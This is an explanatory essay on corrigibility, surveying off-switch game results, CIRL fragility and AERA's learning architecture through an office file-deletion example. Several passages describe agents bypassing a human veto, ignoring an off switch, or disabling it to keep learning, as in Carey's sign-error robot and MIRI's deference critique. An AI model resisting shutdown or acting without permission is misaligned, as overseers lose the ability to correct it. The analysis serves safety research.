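### Why an uncertain agent would let itself be stopped

The same reasoning applies to a more drastic kind of correction, switching the agent off. A robot with a fixed objective usually has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when a robot that is uncertain about its objective would leave its off switch alone.

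In their game, the robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, which is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's beliefs. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait. A rational human will let the robot go ahead if U is positive and switch it off if U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], the same average with negative values of U replaced by 0.

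Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

So waiting is never worse than the better of the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

Suppose the folder has a 10% chance of being a sole copy. If we leave out archiving and the burden of asking, waiting for an answer is worth 9, deleting immediately −11 and doing nothing 0. At a 1% chance, waiting is worth 9.9 and deleting 7.9. In general, if q is the chance of a sole copy, waiting is worth 200q more than deleting immediately, because a correct "no" prevents that much expected loss. The 0.5% threshold is the value of q at which this advantage equals the burden of asking.

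The robot benefits from waiting only because the human's decision depends on U. A power cut would stop good and bad actions alike, so the robot has no reason to leave itself exposed to one. If the robot is already certain of U, the human can't tell it anything new about U. It then gains nothing by waiting for a rational human, and loses something if the human might err.

Making a system more uncertain can make it less useful, because a robot that is too unsure to tell a promising action from a bad one will propose the wrong things. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and excess uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from.

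### People who err, or who can't see what the agent sees

The proof assumes that the human always decides correctly. The authors of the off-switch game knew that this was unrealistic, and gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. To model less extreme cases, they let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting becomes

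Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(override),

where π′ is the slope of π, and an override is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the human's decisions closely track what is good. The second is what overrides would cost if they were random. As the robot grows more confident, the first term shrinks and the human's mistakes matter more.

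Ordinary questions are also less valuable when the manager makes mistakes in answering them. Suppose the manager skims the agent's messages and approves deleting one in ten sole copies. At 90% confidence, asking is then worth 9 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 200 − 1 = 6, which is no better than archiving but still much better than deleting without asking.

A confident agent may stop deferring to a human who makes only a few errors. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adapts an example of Russell's in which an assistant called Rob considers booking a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer is always right, asking first is worth 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob does better by booking without asking once ε exceeds about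 1.2%. Alice's answers could easily be misleading more often than that, because she is misheard, lies, or is mistaken about what she wants.

Rob expects that Alice's "no" would probably be an error, but Neth argues that this justifies not asking only if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. Deference was meant to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly, but they now have to specify the machine's beliefs about those preferences, which may be just as hard. Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. With ε at 2%, Rob loses nothing by hearing Alice's answer, since he can ignore it and book anyway, but he does lose something by promising to obey it. A proof that an agent will always want information is therefore weaker than a proof that it will accept a veto.

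*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues that some disobedience is desirable. It compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers the human's preferences from the orders and acts on its best estimate. The second robot does at least as well on average if its model of the human is correct, and better if the human also makes mistakes. It becomes less obedient as it learns, and in the paper's simulations it eventually followed only the orders that were best for the human.

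The result changes if the model leaves out something the human cares about. Suppose the office agent models the manager's preferences using only the size and age of files. The manager, thinking of a lawsuit, says to keep a large folder from 2015 and delete a small one from last year. No sensible weighting of size and age explains this, so the agent may treat it as a mistake. Milli and colleagues found that missing features made the robot less obedient than it should be, while irrelevant extra features made it more obedient. They conclude that designers should err on the side of obedience for now, and one way to do that is to give the robot a richer model than it seems to need.

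A perfectly rational manager can also lack information that the agent has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate this with another file deletion. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether its deletion script suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, with these payoffs if the script runs:

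| | Script for the old version | Script for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the user's best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4 if the AI runs the old-version script without asking and waits for permission only with the new one. The AI bypasses the user here even though both have the same goal and the user makes no mistakes.

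Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer if the human knows everything it knows, and need never defer if the reverse is true. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can even make the best AI policy less deferential. But if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, the human can safely make the decision. So if the office agent asks only "May I delete Legal_2015?", the manager has to decide with less information than the agent has. A better message would add that the folder holds signed contracts and that the agent found no backup.

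Human feedback isn't free either, and most tasks involve more than one decision. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows that an agent can end up resisting correction after a small change to any one of three assumptions: that there is a single round, that the human is rational, and that feedback is free. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating willingness to accept correction as a matter of degree, and see some hope that a partly willing agent would still protect against the worst outcomes. The folder calculation shows how that could work. If losing a sole copy counted as a loss of 20,000 instead of 200, the agent would need to be a hundred times surer before it stopped asking.

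### When the agent no longer needs to ask

An agent that defers because it is uncertain has less reason to defer as it learns. This is harmless, even desirable, if it learns the right thing. After 199 folders of junk installers, the manager would probably prefer not to be asked about them again. But the agent might become confident and wrong, and then people who want to stop it can no longer rely on its uncertainty to make it defer.

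A programming error can have this effect from the start. In an example from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one case in ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the robot uses 2 + 52θ, which values the risky action at 2 or 54. The robot is still uncertain about θ, but both values exceed the safe action's 1, so nothing the human says can change its choice. In 5% of all cases, this ends in a loss of 50, which outweighs everything the human can gain in the other 95%. An off switch that the robot is free to ignore doesn't help, because the robot interprets the command using the same faulty formula.

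Milli and colleagues suggested a safeguard in which the robot obeys for a while, checks how well its model predicts the human's orders, and acts on its own only if the predictions are good. Carey points out that this fails if the robot can't tell two actions apart. An office agent that recorded both "archive" and "delete" as "remove" would predict the manager's orders perfectly while the manager was asking it to archive, and might then start deleting.

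Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make a more general version of this objection, called the problem of *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour and may try to learn more about it. But it isn't uncertain about whether anyone wants the paperclips, so no answer about colours would make it stop.

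The critics add that an advanced AI may have reason to resist being switched off even while it is uncertain about people's preferences. If it expects to learn those preferences by watching people, it may conclude that it can serve them best by staying on until it has learned enough to act. The model in "The Off-Switch Game" excludes this possibility because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. The paper acknowledges that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide whether to act.

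Defenders of assistance games can reply that the trouble comes from the AI's initial beliefs, not from uncertainty itself. If the AI gives some probability to people's true preferences and interprets their behaviour correctly, more evidence should bring it closer to the truth. It then defers less because people have less need to correct it. Designers can also make sure that some doubt remains, since no finite amount of behaviour settles every question about what people want.

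This reply seems right about where the problem lies, but it is also a large concession. People want an off switch mainly in case the designers made a mistake, which may be in the AI's initial beliefs. Uncertainty about the objective gives an agent good reason to ask about the contracts, but it is weak protection if the agent is wrong about what contracts are worth. Carey therefore recommends a small, separately verified shutdown mechanism that would work even if the rest of the design were faulty.

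### Do language-model agents ask?

Everything so far concerns idealised agents that calculate expected values. As Neth notes, nothing in the transformer architecture behind today's language models obviously corresponds to such a calculation. We therefore need experiments to find out whether these models ask at sensible moments. Software engineering is a convenient place to run them, because automated tests can show whether the agent solved the problem.

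*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started from 500 real bug reports and feature requests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark whose tasks human reviewers had judged sufficiently specified. A language model, GPT-4o, rewrote each one as a vaguer summary, dropping details such as code snippets and error messages. Agents got the full report, only the summary, or the summary plus a simulated user they could question. The simulated user, also GPT-4o, had the full report and the locations of the files to change, and answered "I don't have that information" to any question these didn't cover.

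When the prompt required the agents to ask questions, all six models solved more tasks than with the summary alone, with relative gains of up to 74%. But no model made full use of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with the full report, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, Deepseek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

The researchers then made questions optional and gave each agent either a full report or a summary at random. A good agent would ask about the summaries and leave the full reports alone. The neutral prompt said only that the agent could ask if something was unclear, while the strongest said that asking was critical to success. "Missed" is the share of summaries about which the agent asked nothing, and "needless" is the share of full reports about which it asked anyway:

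| Model | Missed, neutral prompt | Needless, neutral prompt | Missed, strong prompt | Needless, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Encouraging models to ask questions made some of them ask more, but didn't make them much better at judging when to ask. Llama went from guessing to asking about nearly everything, but Deepseek almost stopped asking. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, though it solves fully specified tasks about as well as Claude Sonnet 4. Evidently, a model can be good at a task and still fail to detect when the task description is incomplete.

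Claude Sonnet 4 with the strong prompt had the highest accuracy, at 89%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best, at 84%, with an intermediate prompt that told it to check that it had everything it needed. It missed 9% of the needed questions and asked needlessly 24% of the time. But accuracy treats both errors as equally bad. If a missed question does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a needless one, Claude Sonnet 3.5's results are better. If the ratio were 200 to 1, roughly the stakes of the folder example, even Llama, which asked about everything, would do better than both.

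That last comparison assumes that people keep reading the questions. A manager who gets forty requests a day may start approving them unread. At 90% confidence, asking becomes worse than archiving once the manager approves more than one in ten of the requests that involve a sole copy. Asking too often can therefore make people less careful when their answers matter most.

Agents that ask better questions can ask fewer of them. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask questions, Qwen 3 Coder asked 6.02 per task on average and Claude Sonnet 4 asked 4.03, but they obtained nearly the same amount of information by the researchers' measure. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Deepseek and Qwen asked straight away, often about details they could have looked up. Many of Deepseek's questions were too technical for the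 user to answer, and Qwen sometimes asked where a file was and then searched for it even after the user had answered. Llama asked the fewest questions, 2.61 per task, but they were so general that it learned little.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different types of missing information affect success on software tasks, and uses the results to design training objectives for a model that asks for clarification. This is close to the folder calculation, in which a question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the agent does. Other researchers have trained agents to weigh the burden on the user against success at the task.

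The *Ambig-SWE* experiment probably overstates how easily an agent can get help, since its simulated user was always available and cooperative. Its models are also several generations behind those in use at the end of 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The summaries were vaguer than most real reports, too, which should have made the gaps easier to notice. "Free up space by Friday," by contrast, doesn't look vague, so an agent that decides whether to ask by looking for gaps in the wording would probably go straight to work. To notice the contracts, it would have to reconsider whether to ask before each deletion, when it knows which folder it is about to delete.

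## How did the AERA system learn a task from a small starting program?

An agent that asks about every folder is little help, so it has to learn some of the answers from its own work. AERA was an early attempt to build a machine that could do this. Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson designed it with colleagues, and they hoped similar systems would control robots, power grids, cars and industrial plants. Programmers couldn't supply all the necessary knowledge by hand, so they wanted to write only a small starting program and have the machine produce the rest as it worked.

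AERA stands for Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. "Autocatalytic" means that its parts produce one another. As AERA runs, they create new parts and delete the ones that perform badly. "Endogenous" means that AERA's behaviour comes from its own goals and knowledge, so an outside operator can instruct it but can't control it directly. "Reflective" means that AERA records its own operation and can learn from those records as it does from its sensors.

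### The seed

The starting program is called the *seed*. In it, the programmer writes one or more *drives*, which are top-level goals or constraints. A drive can be as vague as "keep operating successfully", and AERA can't directly observe whether it has achieved such a goal. So the programmer also writes *top-level models*, which specify some observable event, such as a reward from the machine's owner, as evidence of success.

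For the office agent, a drive might be to keep the manager satisfied, and a top-level model might count the word "thanks" as evidence of satisfaction. This sign can mislead, because the manager could thank the agent on Friday and find the contracts missing in March. But AERA needs some sign, because it can learn only if a drive in its seed refers to at least one variable it can observe, as Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2019) explain in *Cumulative Learning*.

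The first agent built on AERA, called S1, had to learn to take part in interviews. One of its top-level goals was "pleasing the interviewer". *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2014) defines this as getting the interviewer to say "thank you" or ask a new question. For the simpler of two experiments, S1's starting program, or seed, also contained four commands (move hand, grab, release and point at), some models of what they do, and the categories of data it would receive, such as an object's colour or a speaker's role. S1 had to work out for itself how people conduct an interview.

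### Models that run forwards and backwards

AERA stores what it observes as *facts*. Each fact has a likelihood between 0 and 1 and a period during which AERA takes it to be true, because the world changes. AERA stores its knowledge of cause and effect as *models*, which are tiny programs that each link a left pattern to a right pattern. When an event matches the left pattern, the model predicts that something matching the right pattern will follow. Models can include simple linear equations, for instance to calculate where a moving hand will be in half a second.

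AERA runs the same model backwards when it has a goal. Suppose S1 is the interviewee, and its goal is to get a blue cube to the spot where the interviewer is pointing. One model links moving a hand that holds an object to a change in the object's position. Running it backwards produces the sub-goal of holding the cube and moving the hand. Another model links the grab command to holding an object, and running it backwards produces the sub-goal of grabbing the cube, which S1 can do immediately. After grabbing the cube, S1 runs the models forwards again to predict where the cube will end up.

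Some models specify when other models apply. This is how S1 learned that it had to grab an object before moving it. A model can also block another. If AERA has reasons both for and against running a model, it compares the strongest piece of evidence on each side.

If it has time, AERA simulates the consequences of a sub-goal before acting on it. It drops the sub-goal if pursuing it would defeat a more valuable goal, or if AERA predicts that it can get the same result by a more valuable route. An office agent built like this could detect, before moving a folder, that the move would break a link that another of its goals depends on.

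Nivel and colleagues kept the models small so that AERA could add or remove one without disturbing much else and use the same model in many tasks. AERA has no separate module for planning or learning. Planning and learning both result from thousands of small programs working at the same time.

### What to compute first

AERA never has time to run every model on every input, so it has to choose. Nivel and colleagues call the processing of one input by one program a *job*, and AERA constantly recalculates the priority of each job. The calculation starts with how well each model has done so far:

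Reliability = successes / (trials + 1)

A model's reliability is its number of successes divided by one more than its number of trials. A model with one success in one trial has a reliability of 1/2, and one with nine successes in nine trials has 9/10. The extra 1 in the denominator keeps a few lucky successes from counting as much as a long record.

The likelihood of a prediction is the product of the reliabilities of all the models in the chain that led to it. Three models with a reliability of 0.9 each give 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, so long chains of reasoning count for less. AERA treats goals the same way, except that their chains start from a drive, and the programmer sets the drive's likelihood. Nivel and colleagues leave this starting value out of their printed formula, but on the natural reading it is the first factor:

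Likelihood of a sub-goal = likelihood of the drive × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

Here r₁ to rₖ are the reliabilities of the models between the drive and the sub-goal. Nivel and colleagues call the drive's number a likelihood, but it works more like a weight. Suppose the programmer gives the office agent a drive to free space, with a likelihood of 0.9, and a drive to avoid complaints, with a likelihood of 0.3. If two models with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 lead from each drive to a sub-goal, the space sub-goal gets 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648 and the complaints sub-goal gets 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.216. The sub-goals keep the programmer's three-to-one ratio. Experience can make the models more reliable, but no sub-goal's value can exceed the number its drive started with, and a concern that no drive covers produces no sub-goals of its own.

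AERA also considers how soon something is due:

Urgency = 1 − time left / (longest time left + U)

The longest time left is the furthest deadline among everything AERA is considering, and U is a small positive number that keeps the urgency of that item above zero. If the furthest deadline is 96 hours away and U is 4 hours, something due in 96 hours has an urgency of 0.04 and something due in 10 hours has 0.9. (Taken literally, the formula gives an item whose deadline has passed the maximum urgency of 1. Nivel and colleagues clearly intend the opposite, because they describe the urgency of an expired goal as zero.)

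Multiplying the two gives the expected value:

Expected value = urgency × likelihood

If the space sub-goal is due on Friday, 96 hours away, its expected value is 0.04 × 0.648 = 0.026. A complaint that needs an answer within 10 hours has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.216 = 0.194, so on Monday the agent deals with the complaint first, even though its programmer gave complaints a third as much weight. AERA also lowers a goal's expected value if it predicts that the desired result will happen anyway.

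Finally, AERA works out the priority of the job:

Priority = utility of the model × expected value of the input

For a job that runs a model forwards, the model's utility depends on the most valuable unachieved goal the model has produced. For a job that runs it backwards, the utility depends on the model's most valuable prediction. In both cases AERA divides by the highest such figure for any model, so utility never exceeds 1. If the model that deals with complaints has a utility of 0.5, the job of working out how to answer this complaint has a priority of 0.5 × 0.194 = 0.097.

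AERA's goals therefore influence which predictions it makes, and its predictions influence which goals it works on. It runs the jobs with the highest priority first, and many of the others never run. When computing power is short, AERA runs only the most promising jobs, but when there is some to spare, it also explores more speculative ideas.

### Learning by surprise

AERA builds new models when an outcome is unexpected, either because a prediction failed or because AERA reached a goal without predicting that it would. Each time AERA makes a prediction or sets a goal, it creates a small program that collects events until the deadline. To explain an unexpected outcome, this program discards the events that existing models have already used and sorts the rest by time. Each remaining event, or group of simultaneous events, becomes the left side of a candidate model, with the unexpected outcome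 on the right.

AERA's learning relies on the rule of thumb that causes come before their effects, which Nivel and colleagues admit is closer to guessing than to proving. Suppose the office agent moves a folder of drafts, predicts that nobody will mind, and gets a complaint an hour later. During that hour, someone restarted the server and a colleague renamed a spreadsheet. The agent would build one model in which moving drafts leads to complaints, another in which restarting the server does, and a third in which renaming a spreadsheet does. It would keep all three until it had seen more restarts and more renamed spreadsheets.

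AERA can tolerate poor guesses because a new model has little influence until it has a record of successful predictions. A model with few trials has a low reliability, which reduces the likelihood of everything it predicts. If its predictions keep failing and its reliability drops below a threshold, AERA stops using them but keeps checking them in the background, and uses them again if the model improves. If the reliability drops below a second, lower threshold, AERA deletes the model.

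The reliability formula also reacts slowly when a model with a long record of success stops working. A model that has succeeded in 990 of 999 trials has a reliability of 0.99. If the world changed and the model became useless, it would have to fail more than 980 times in a row before its reliability fell below 0.5. Nivel and colleagues noticed this problem, so AERA decides whether to retire a model using a version of reliability based on a fixed number of trials.

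AERA prioritizes surprises by how much they change its success rates. If one type of prediction used to come true 90% of the time and now comes true only 70%, AERA gives more priority to explaining the failures. It does the same for successes when it starts to achieve a type of goal more often than it can explain. A surprise that hardly changes the success rate gets no priority.

### Which bus goes to the university?

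Nivel and colleagues use an example about buses to show how AERA generalises from single cases. It starts with the overly broad model that any bus, whatever its colour, line number and licence plate, goes to Reykjavik University. Then it observes four buses:

| Bus | Goes to the university? | What AERA adds |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow, line 19, plate SX445 | Yes | This exact bus goes there |
| Yellow, line 19, plate KH203 | Yes | Yellow buses on line 19 go there |
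| Yellow, line 14, plate PK238 | No | This exact bus doesn't go there |
| Yellow, line 15, plate UH714 | No | Yellow buses don't go there |

When two cases have the same outcome and differ in some detail, AERA replaces that detail with a variable. The first two buses differ only in their plates, so it adds a rule for yellow buses on line 19 with any plate. The rule accounts for two successes out of two, and its reliability is 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3. After the two buses that go elsewhere, AERA lowers the rule's reliability to 2/(4 + 1) = 2/5.

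The drop is odd because the rule about line 19 has made no mistakes, and it doesn't apply to the buses on lines 14 and 15. In this calculation, reliability measures how much of the accumulated evidence a rule accounts for, not how often the rule is right when it applies. A correct but narrow rule could therefore have a low score for a long time. The score still works for choosing between rules that compete to explain the same evidence, which is how AERA uses it here.

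By the same count, the rule that yellow buses don't go to the university also has a reliability of 2/5. It is too broad because it also covers line 19, so AERA adds an exception for that line. If later buses fit the pattern, AERA stops using the rules about individual buses and deletes them.

AERA also learns which details to ignore. Once it has a rule that works for any plate, it stops looking for plates, so the original model, which needs a plate, can no longer run. When a bus on line 19 reaches the university anyway, AERA has achieved its goal without predicting it. This leads it to build a simpler model with only the colour and the line number.

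In the same way, an office agent could learn that an old installer's name and exact size don't matter. But its rules could only use properties it has information about. If nothing on the drive shows whether a folder has a backup, the agent couldn't learn a rule about backups from any number of examples.

Nivel and colleagues call the whole process recursive self-improvement because better models produce better goals and predictions, these draw AERA's attention to more useful data, and it uses that data to build even better models. They call it bounded because AERA has a fixed mission, limited resources and some parts it can't rewrite, including the part that manages its motivations.

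### Learning to interview

S1 learned by watching two people talk in a kind of video call. Each saw the other as an animated figure across a desk with objects on it. Motion sensors tracked their heads and arms, and a speech recogniser passed on each word with its time. After watching for a while, S1 took the place of one of them and continued the conversation with the other. It had to be able to play either the interviewer or the interviewee.

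In the first experiment, the desk held three cubes and two spheres, each red or blue. The interviewer gave instructions, for example pointing at a spot and saying to take a cube and put it "there", and the interviewee silently obeyed. S1 watched for about 2.5 minutes, or 17 turns, and then played both roles. Nivel and colleagues found no errors in the recordings.

S1's seed contained only the idea of moving things with its own hand, but as interviewer S1 learned that it could also get an object moved by asking the other person. It learned to connect the word "there" with a pointing gesture. It also learned that "it" in "put it there" refers to the object the interviewer had just mentioned, because that object was the target of S1's most valuable goal at that moment, and so of its highest-priority jobs.

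The second experiment was much harder. The objects were a can, two bottles, a cardboard box, a newspaper and a wooden cube, and the interviewer asked what they were made of and how people recycle them. The speakers used 100 words in many combinations, and S1 received no grammar. It watched for about 20 hours, or 8,000 turns, about 470 times as many turns as before. Nivel and colleagues attribute the increase to the far greater number of possible sentences. Again they found no errors in either role, including in S1's word order, gestures and timing.

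The researchers also searched statistically for sequences of events that recurred with similar timing. The most common pattern, a question followed by an answer, had similar timing whether or not S1 took part. Conversations between two people contained more complex patterns than those with S1, because S1 had a somewhat smaller range of behaviour.

One variation comes closest to testing underspecified circumstances. In the interviews that S1 watched, the interviewer interrupted the interviewee near the end because time was running out. When S1 took over as interviewer, the interviewee deliberately gave long answers to the first questions, which S1 had never seen anyone do. S1 predicted that the interview would overrun and fail to meet its goals, so it interrupted. A script that copied the interviewer's timing would have waited until near the end, but S1 had connected interrupting with the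 deadline, so it could use the same action in a new situation.

### How much the interviews prove

The tests were short, so zero errors is less impressive than it sounds. In their 2014 paper, Nivel and colleagues say the recordings lasted about 10 minutes for the first experiment and 15 for the second, although the 2013 report mentions tens of minutes for each role in the second. At the pace of the interviews that S1 had watched, 15 minutes would contain about 100 turns. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if no errors occur in n independent trials, the true error rate could still be up to about 3/n, or 3% in this case.

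The people were also a narrow sample. In the first experiment, both were system developers. In the second, the team tested S1 by having it talk to one of the people it had watched. They didn't try it with strangers. Nivel and colleagues argue that its skills would probably carry over to others because the participants weren't actors and had no script. That may be true, but the participants did keep to an agreed range of words and gestures. The speech recogniser had made so many mistakes that the team restricted its output to the 100 permitted words, so S1 never had to deal with a word outside that list or a question on another subject.

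The interviews don't show whether the method can handle much larger problems. Nivel and colleagues say their work was too recent to show this, and they planned more prototypes. The increase from 2.5 minutes to 20 hours isn't encouraging, though two data points from such different tasks don't establish a trend. The team also didn't use some of the design's most ambitious features in S1, including AERA's existing ability to model its own computation and so control it better, for example by changing its thresholds when it was overloaded.

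Learning only by surprise has other drawbacks. AERA had trouble finding causes that it couldn't observe directly, and it couldn't learn that two things were similar or equivalent. It also had no curiosity, in the sense of forming a hypothesis and designing an experiment to test it. The developers had tried having an agent make exploratory movements, as babies do, but they had to write the goals for these movements by hand, so they left the technique out of S1. An agent like S1 would check whether a backup existed only if its models already linked backups to one of its goals.

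The task is easy by the standards of 2026. A current language model can discuss recycling glass bottles without watching any interviews, because it has read so much about the subject. S1, by contrast, started with almost nothing and learned from 20 hours of conversation. It kept what it learned in explicit cause-and-effect rules that a programmer could, in principle, inspect one at a time.

### Proof, experience and the Gödel machine

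One of AERA's designers, Jürgen Schmidhuber, had earlier proposed a very different self-improving system, the *Gödel machine*. It consists of a program that solves problems and another that searches for ways to rewrite the whole system. The machine makes a change only after proving that, according to its stated utility function, making the change is better than continuing to search. Nobody had built one when Nivel and colleagues published their report in 2013.

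They doubted that anyone could make the search for proofs practical. The programmer would have to supply either extremely powerful axioms or enough computing power for a vast search, and each proof would have to cover every later rewrite that a change might lead to. AERA doesn't require a proof. It adds a small model whenever it has a possible explanation for a surprise, and removes models that perform badly. Nivel and colleagues write that the surviving models are only the best available, "not the best possible".

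The office agent might consider a new rule such as "files that nobody has opened for six years are safe to delete". A Gödel machine would have to prove that adopting the rule would increase its utility, whereas an AERA agent would adopt it provisionally, with a low reliability, and see how it worked out. AERA's approach is far more practical, but the rule could build up a good record for months before the agent applied it to the folder of contracts. Nivel and colleagues acknowledge the related weakness that AERA's changes to itself will be useless if the environment is deceptive or gives it too little information.

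The argument for letting AERA change itself freely also depends on the changes being small. A new model has little influence at first, and AERA can delete it later, which limits the harm a bad model does to AERA's knowledge. But these limits don't apply to the harm an action does in the world, such as the loss of a file, because deleting the model doesn't undo the action.

### AERA and NARS

AERA has much more in common with NARS, Pei Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. AERA's designers had adopted Wang's definition of intelligence. In both systems, knowledge comes from experience and later experience can overturn it. Both also treat thinking as dividing limited time among many small tasks.

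NARS can reason by analogy and recognise that two things are similar or equivalent, neither of which AERA could do in 2013. AERA builds time into every fact and goal, whereas NARS handled time only in an outer layer of its logic, so Nivel and colleagues considered NARS harder to use for controlling a machine in real time. Wang also had a different aim, which was to capture general features of human intelligence, while the AERA team wanted to control machinery. In the shared drive example, AERA's handling of deadlines would help the agent finish "by Friday", and NARS's analogies would help it with an unfamiliar type of file.

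The two teams later worked together on *cumulative learning*, which Thórisson and colleagues, including Wang, define roughly as using one unified body of knowledge to keep absorbing new information from many contexts. A cumulative learner can learn at any time. It fits each new piece of information into what it already knows and replaces whatever turns out to be wrong.

Thórisson and colleagues doubt that a learner meets one clearly separate task after another, as much other research on continual learning assumes. They ask whether playing tennis against Roger Federer is a different task from playing against Rafael Nadal or a child, and whether squash is a different task again. Similarly, clearing space on the shared drive, archiving a finished project and tidying a colleague's folder overlap so much that an agent couldn't easily store a separate set of lessons for each.

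Cumulative learners also have to avoid *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new learning wipes out old learning. In *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format*, Eberding (2022) trained several systems on a standard task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, then changed the task, retrained them, and changed it back. Most never did as well on the changed task as they had at the start, and they did even worse when the original task returned. Only NARS ended up about as good as it had been at the start. AERA's separate small models should also offer some protection against forgetting, but this is inferred from its design, not shown by this test.

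### What became of AERA

Teams at Reykjavik University and the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines are still developing AERA as a research project, with funding from Cisco since 2019, according to OpenAERA's *Welcome to AERA*. They now also call it the Autonomous Empirical Reasoning Architecture. The page describes AERA as the only system so far that achieves bounded recursive self-improvement, but this claim depends heavily on how the developers define the term. In OpenAERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they say it was difficult to coordinate huge numbers of tiny processes to within a few milliseconds, and they describe many of the engineering problems as "only partially solved".

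The developers have published the code as OpenAERA, with a checklist of which functions they have demonstrated, explained or documented. As of May 2026, they had ticked learning from the failed prediction of a fact, but not learning from the unexpected achievement of a desired fact. Both kinds of surprise drove learning in the 2013 design, so the public version may not yet do everything that Nivel and colleagues described.

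AERA has also had some influence on other designs. *ActPC-Chem* (2024) proposes a system that learns by rewriting its own rules, and notes that AERA, like this system, predicts events, measures its errors and adjusts its models. But it rejects some of AERA's choices about how to represent and run those models because they don't always fit its own mathematics.

In the standard version of AERA, a model applies only if all its preconditions hold, so an agent that had learned to pick up large cubes would have no plan for a large sphere. In the most relevant later work for underspecified tasks, *Causal Generalization via Goal-Driven Analogy*, Sheikhlar and Thórisson (2024) added a way to reason by analogy when a situation only partly matches what AERA knows. This fills one of the gaps that the 2013 report had identified in comparison with NARS.

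When AERA has a goal and no model fits exactly, the new method looks for a model that fits partly. It measures familiarity as the number of properties that the known and new situations share, divided by the number of all properties in the comparison. It then builds a new model without the properties that don't match, and sets its confidence as follows:

Confidence in the new model = familiarity × confidence in the old model

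Sheikhlar and Thórisson tested this with a simulated robot arm. They first taught it to open its gripper slightly for a small cube and widely for a large one. Then they gave it objects with new shapes but familiar sizes, including a large sphere. Three of the four known conditions for grasping a large cube also held for the sphere, so the familiarity was 0.75. The arm dropped the condition about shape, tried the wide grip and succeeded, which raised its confidence that size was what mattered. The demonstration used only a handful of objects, and Sheikhlar and Thórisson leave larger problems and real robots to future work.

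The method is promising when an agent knows its goal but not the means, such as how to grip a new object. It would be riskier for deciding what to delete. A folder of contracts might match a folder of old installers in age, size and last-opened date, and differ only in file type. Its familiarity would then be 0.75, as it was for the sphere. The property that didn't match turned out to be irrelevant for the sphere, but it would matter most for the contracts, and the agent would learn this only by deleting them.

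## How do language-model agents learn from their own work?

AERA had to learn almost everything from experience, but a language-model agent starts with a vast amount of general knowledge. The lessons it still needs are mostly specific to its workplace, such as which folders the lawyers use or who looks after the contracts. It needs somewhere to store these lessons after a session ends.

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides a language-model agent into a model and a harness, whose functions include managing the agent's memory. An agent can therefore learn through changes to the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or to the text and programs in the harness. *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), by Engram, a company that builds memory for agents, describes text as the main way today's agents accumulate knowledge.

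### One cycle on the shared drive

Suppose that on Tuesday the office agent moves a folder of design drafts, unopened for 14 months, to cheaper storage. The move frees 40 gigabytes and produces no error, so the agent judges it a success. The harness keeps a *transcript*, a full record of the agent's commands, their results and any messages.

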